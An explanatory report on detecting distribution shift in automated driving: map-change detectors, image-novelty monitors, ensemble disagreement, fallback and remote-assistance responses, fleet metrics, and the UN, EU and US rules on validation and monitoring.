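A car with a stored map can check where the map differs from what its sensors detect. In RTMap, Du and colleagues give the network the stored map much as MapEX does. They also add false elements to the training maps and don't pair them with anything real in advance, so the network learns to give false elements low confidence. On the road, the car treats stored elements with low confidence as outdated, and detected elements that it cannot match to the map as new.

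The car's average sideways error in estimating its position fell from 16 to 13 cm when it used only the map elements it classified as still present.

RTMap was much worse at detecting the changes themselves. In a test with real pedestrian crossings that road authorities had added or removed, it correctly classified 48.9% of the changed cases and 66.0% of the unchanged ones. Random guessing would get about 50% of each. Du and colleagues call RTMap particularly sensitive to changes because the older method in their comparison found only 40.0% of them. But RTMap's average across changed and unchanged cases, 57.4%, is well below the 73% that Lambert and Hays reported for their best network, though the two tests may have used different views.

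### Why most alarms can be false

Even a far better detector would raise mostly false alarms, because so few places have changed. Suppose 0.7% of map tiles have changed, about the rate in Pittsburgh over five months. A detector catches 90% of the changes and raises a false alarm on 2% of the unchanged tiles. Among 100,000 tiles, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
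| Changed tiles | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Unchanged tiles | 1,986 | 97,314 | 99,300 |
| All tiles | 2,616 | 97,384 | 100,000 |

Only 630 of the 2,616 alarms (about 24%) are real. With RTMap's measured accuracy, about 1% of alarms would be real, hardly more than the 0.7% for tiles picked at random.

Keeping the map up to date makes the share of alarms that are real even smaller, because fewer changes are left to find. Lambert and Hays's fleet encountered a change about once in 18,124 tile entries. At that rate, the hypothetical detector would raise about 400 false alarms for every real one.

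The detector may still be useful, depending on what an alarm triggers. A car that drives 3 km crosses about 100 tiles and has about two false alarms. That would be intolerable if the car braked hard each time, but probably acceptable if it only relied less on the map for a few seconds.

### How unusual is the camera image?

A monitor can also check whether a camera image resembles the training data. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, did this with vision foundation models, which are large networks already trained on a wide variety of images. Such a model turns each image into a list of at least several hundred numbers. Keser and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to the lists from ordinary driving images, mostly from the Cityscapes dataset. They counted an image as unusual if its list was improbable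 under this distribution.

They set the threshold so that the monitor accepted 95% of ordinary images, then measured how many unusual images it also accepted. The table shows results for the monitor that did best overall.

| Type of unusual image | Share the monitor missed |
|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16% |
| Artificially inserted objects | 2% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% |
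| Real fog | 8% |
| Night | 2% |
| Artificial rain | 2% or less |
| Real rain | 35% |
| Snow | 4% |

The artificial rain images show drops on the lens, which are easy to recognize. A developer who tested the monitor only on these images would conclude that it detects rain almost perfectly, but it missed about a third of the images from real rainy streets. Validating a mapping network on artificial map changes can mislead developers in the same way.

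The results are still a clear improvement. Seven older methods, which look for signs of trouble inside the perception network or in its output, missed between 43% and 97% of the images with real obstacles. But a false alarm rate of 5% on ordinary images is high. A monitor that judged each image separately, at ten images a second, would raise 30 false alarms a minute. Averaging the scores over several seconds would reduce the number of false alarms but make a brief hazard easier to miss.

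A car may still read an unusual image correctly. To test whether unusual images lead to more errors, Keser and colleagues had networks trained on Cityscapes label Indian street scenes. One network scored 43.6 on all the images and 49.4 on the quarter that the monitor rated most familiar, so the monitor can pick out riskier images to some extent. But it classed essentially all the Indian scenes as unusual, so its alarm would sound almost constantly on an Indian road. That could alert an operator that a car has arrived somewhere new, but it wouldn't show which moments are dangerous.

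This kind of monitor, which scores only images, can miss an outdated map. After a lane is repainted, the camera image and the old map each look normal on their own, so the mismatch can be detected only by comparing them.

### Do several planners agree?

An older idea is to train several copies of a planner and see whether they agree. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained each copy on a different random sample of the same expert drives. Copy k estimates qₖ(y), the likelihood that an expert would drive path y in the current scene. With K copies, the uncertainty about the path is the variance

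u(y) = Var[log q₁(y), …, log q_K(y)]

If three copies give log values of −2, −3 and −4, the variance is about 0.7, compared with about 24.7 for values of −2, −3 and −13. The larger variance suggests that the copies have not learned how to handle the scene. The planner can also act on the disagreement by comparing each path's lowest rating and choosing the path where it is highest. It would then avoid a path that two copies rate well and the third rates as disastrous.

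Filos and colleagues trained several copies of a driving network in a simulated town without roundabouts, then tested them on roundabouts. The cautious planner that used these copies succeeded in 42% of runs, which is still poor but better than the 20% for the best earlier planners. It didn't clearly commit fewer violations per kilometre than they did. The variance among the copies 4 seconds before a crash was a useful warning, whereas the likelihood from a single network was not.

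Copies trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. If they have all learned to rely on the stored map, an outdated map will lead them all to the same wrong lane, and the variance will stay low.

### Slow down, distrust the map or stop

Once a monitor raises an alarm, slowing down is often the least disruptive response. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², needs 150 m to stop, but a warning 4 seconds ahead leaves only 120 m. At 15 m/s, the car needs 37.5 m to stop and the same warning leaves 60 m. Slowing down early therefore helps the car respond in time to later warnings.

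If the alarm concerns the map, the car can rely more on its sensors. This works only if the network that processes the sensor data has not learned to copy the map, and only for the part of the road that the sensors can detect.

Sikar and Garcez (2024) argue in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* that an autonomous system should halt or hand over control once the measured shift passes a threshold. When they brightened the camera images in a toy simulation, the steering became unsafe at an increase of somewhere between 40 and 80 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. That range applies to one simulated car and one kind of shift, so developers would have to find the threshold for their own system.

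A minimal risk condition is the state a car ends up in after abandoning a trip. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* points out that a safety case limited to an ODD is valid only if the car has ways to stay inside that ODD. The paper also argues for a hierarchy of these conditions, because a car with a failing sensor has fewer options than one working normally. For example, a car that meets unexpected snow on a freeway might take the next exit if it can, use the shoulder if it can't, and stop in its lane only as a last resort.

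### Asking a remote human

A robotaxi can also ask a remote assistant what to do. Koopman argues in the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that current robotaxis depend on this help for their safety. Developers can't train on every rare situation because there are far too many, and an unfamiliar situation may just be an odd combination of ordinary things. For example, a person may have a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car stops, lets the person cross and drives on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign.

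According to Koopman, remote help is safe only if four things go right:

- The car knows when to ask.
- The assistant understands the situation, including what happened before the request.
- The assistant has enough time and control to resolve it.
- The company keeps dangerous mistakes by assistants rare, because the car usually can't correct them.

Koopman considers getting a car to ask for help at the right time a huge technical challenge, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for. The monitors described above are attempts to solve this problem, and their miss rates support Koopman's view. Koopman also claims that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of the four. This claim is not very informative, because almost any mistake by the car can count as a failure to ask for help in time.

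A more sensitive monitor creates more work for the assistants. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes 2 minutes. About 33 assistants would be busy at any moment, so a team of 50 would normally be enough. But if every alarm from the hypothetical map detector became a request, and the cars averaged 18 km/h, the false alarms alone would keep about 400 assistants busy. The car therefore needs to be able to respond to most alarms by itself.

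The same team would also fall behind in an event like the San Francisco power failure. If 300 of the 1,000 cars asked for help at once, the last would wait 10 minutes. Koopman estimates that an assistant can need tens of seconds or more just to understand a complex scene, so the wait could be longer. Koopman urges companies to plan for such surges, including those caused by hurricanes and earthquakes they have not yet experienced.

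### Which numbers should a fleet watch?

Some shifts are too gradual to detect from any one car's data but can show up in data from the whole fleet. Useful indicators include hard braking, requests for help, and mismatches between the map and the sensors. Suppose a fleet normally has 20 hard-braking events a week near roadworks, and one week it has 35. If the events are independent, chance alone would produce 35 or more in about one week in 700.

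Injury crashes are too rare to give early warning of a change in conditions. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles, a fleet that drives 1 million miles a week has fewer than one a week on average. If the rate doubled, the increase would probably take two or three months to become apparent.

As with the freeway incidents, developers also need to know how many separate places the events come from and how many roadworks the cars passed.

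Hodge and colleagues recommend an update strategy to go with the monitoring. It sets out what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its impact and how to decide on a repair.

### Correcting the map for every car

When one car detects a change, the operator can correct the map for all the others. RTMap does this by combining observations from several cars in the same place, giving more weight to lines whose positions the network estimates with less uncertainty. In tests on six groups of drives along straight roads, the map score was 45.6 mAP on the second pass and 57.6 on the third. Standard methods without a shared map averaged between 37.1 and 39.9. With only six groups, the exact gain is uncertain.

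Waiting for a second car to confirm a change removes many false alarms. In the earlier example, if two cars made independent mistakes, they would both report 567 of the 700 changed tiles but only about 40 of the unchanged ones, so about 93% of the confirmed changes would be real. If half of the false alarms instead had a lasting cause, such as a worn line that every car misreads, the two cars would both wrongly report about 1,000 unchanged tiles, and only 36% of the confirmed changes would be real.

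A false correction can do more harm than a false alarm in a single car, because every car then receives the same wrong map. RTMap cannot yet reliably distinguish a permanent change from a temporary obstruction, so a crossing hidden by a parked lorry might look like one that has been removed. It relies on observations from later drives to gradually outweigh such mistakes. Until an update arrives, each car must handle the real change by itself.

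### What to retest after an update

A correction changes the system that the developers validated, even if it only changes the map. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments in which developers have to show that each change is adequate, that they have implemented and deployed it correctly, and that their tools for making changes are good enough. The templates also list possible "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be wrong, such as tests that covered too little.

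In driving, the tests to repeat depend on what changed:

| Change | What it can invalidate | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New map | Results for the corrected streets and their approaches | Recent drives there, with the old and the new map |
| New software | Any earlier result, including the monitor's thresholds | Closed-loop drives in every city, and incidents that played no part in the repair |
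| Wider ODD | The assumed mix of conditions | The new conditions, and the monitor's false alarms in them |

Developers have to update the monitor and the planner together. Keser and colleagues fitted their monitor to the perception network's training data, so it detected conditions that were unusual for that network. If developers later add rainy drives to the monitor's data but don't retrain the network, the monitor stops raising alarms in rain even though the network handles rain no better than before. If they retrain only the network, the monitor keeps raising alarms about conditions the car can now handle.

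Retesting also matters because retraining may fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 report that a school district tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that unwanted behavior is hard to remove from networks trained end to end. A system that learns from human answers while it drives, as Filos and colleagues proposed, would be even harder to keep validated, because it changes each time it learns and can forget what it learned earlier.

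### What industry standards ask for

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as when low sun blinds a camera that is working as designed. Developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring the system in use. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers derive requirements for their datasets, including how well the data cover the intended conditions, and plan safety measures for when the system is in operation.

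UL 4600 calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The case should also cover what happens when a car leaves its operational design domain (ODD), and developers should track indicators that show whether the case's claims still hold. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the standard as an example of setting high-level objectives without prescribing exactly how to meet them. None of the three standards requires training and test data to come from separate areas or sets a minimum accuracy for shift detectors.

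### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gives January 2027 as the date the rules are expected to take effect, but WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported at the time that they would take effect in about a month.

The forum added the same rules to two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries recognize each other's approvals, so once one country approves a car, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The law firm Sidley (2026) notes that each country in that agreement has to implement the rules through its own process.

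Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, show that their test environments are credible, and monitor and report how the cars perform in use. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests.

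The UN's public summaries give no numerical threshold for how closely test data must resemble deployment, which leaves much of the choice of evidence to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has to argue that its data are representative, and an assessor has to judge that argument. The assessor would need to ask whether the test roads also appeared in training and how the system performed with maps that were actually out of date.

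The rules are also flexible about how a car ends a drive it cannot continue. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the rules specify when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition, but not how it gets there or exactly what the end state is. Under the guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. A manufacturer must report a failure to reach this condition. But the engineering society SAE points out, in a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the text doesn't require a report when a car reaches it in an unsafe place. On that reading, a robotaxi that stops in the middle of a junction might not count as a failure, though other reporting duties could still apply.

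The guidance could clarify some of these expectations without adding obligations. It was still a draft in mid-2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) scheduled a refined version for September.

### Rules in the EU and the United States

The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, cover the manufacturer's safety management system, the traffic scenarios relevant to the vehicle, and the criteria for judging validation results, including those from simulation. The EU therefore defines more of the scenarios in advance, but the manufacturer still supplies the validation results. The manufacturer must also report specified data from cars in use to the authorities. The rules limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. A 2026 act begins to lift that limit, starting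 with automated valet parking.

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need government approval before selling them. In January, NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the draft UN rules and on how they might relate to any future US action. The US vote in June did not by itself make the UN rules US law. NHTSA has meanwhile been looking for rules to remove, and has asked for comments on safety standards that may no longer serve a purpose (Covington, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear*, 2026).

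US federal monitoring depends heavily on incident reports and recalls. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to reinstate its reporting requirements for automated driving for three years, while demanding less of companies and focusing more on safety-critical information. Crash reports alone would not have revealed that Waymo vehicles entered closed freeway lanes in the autumn.
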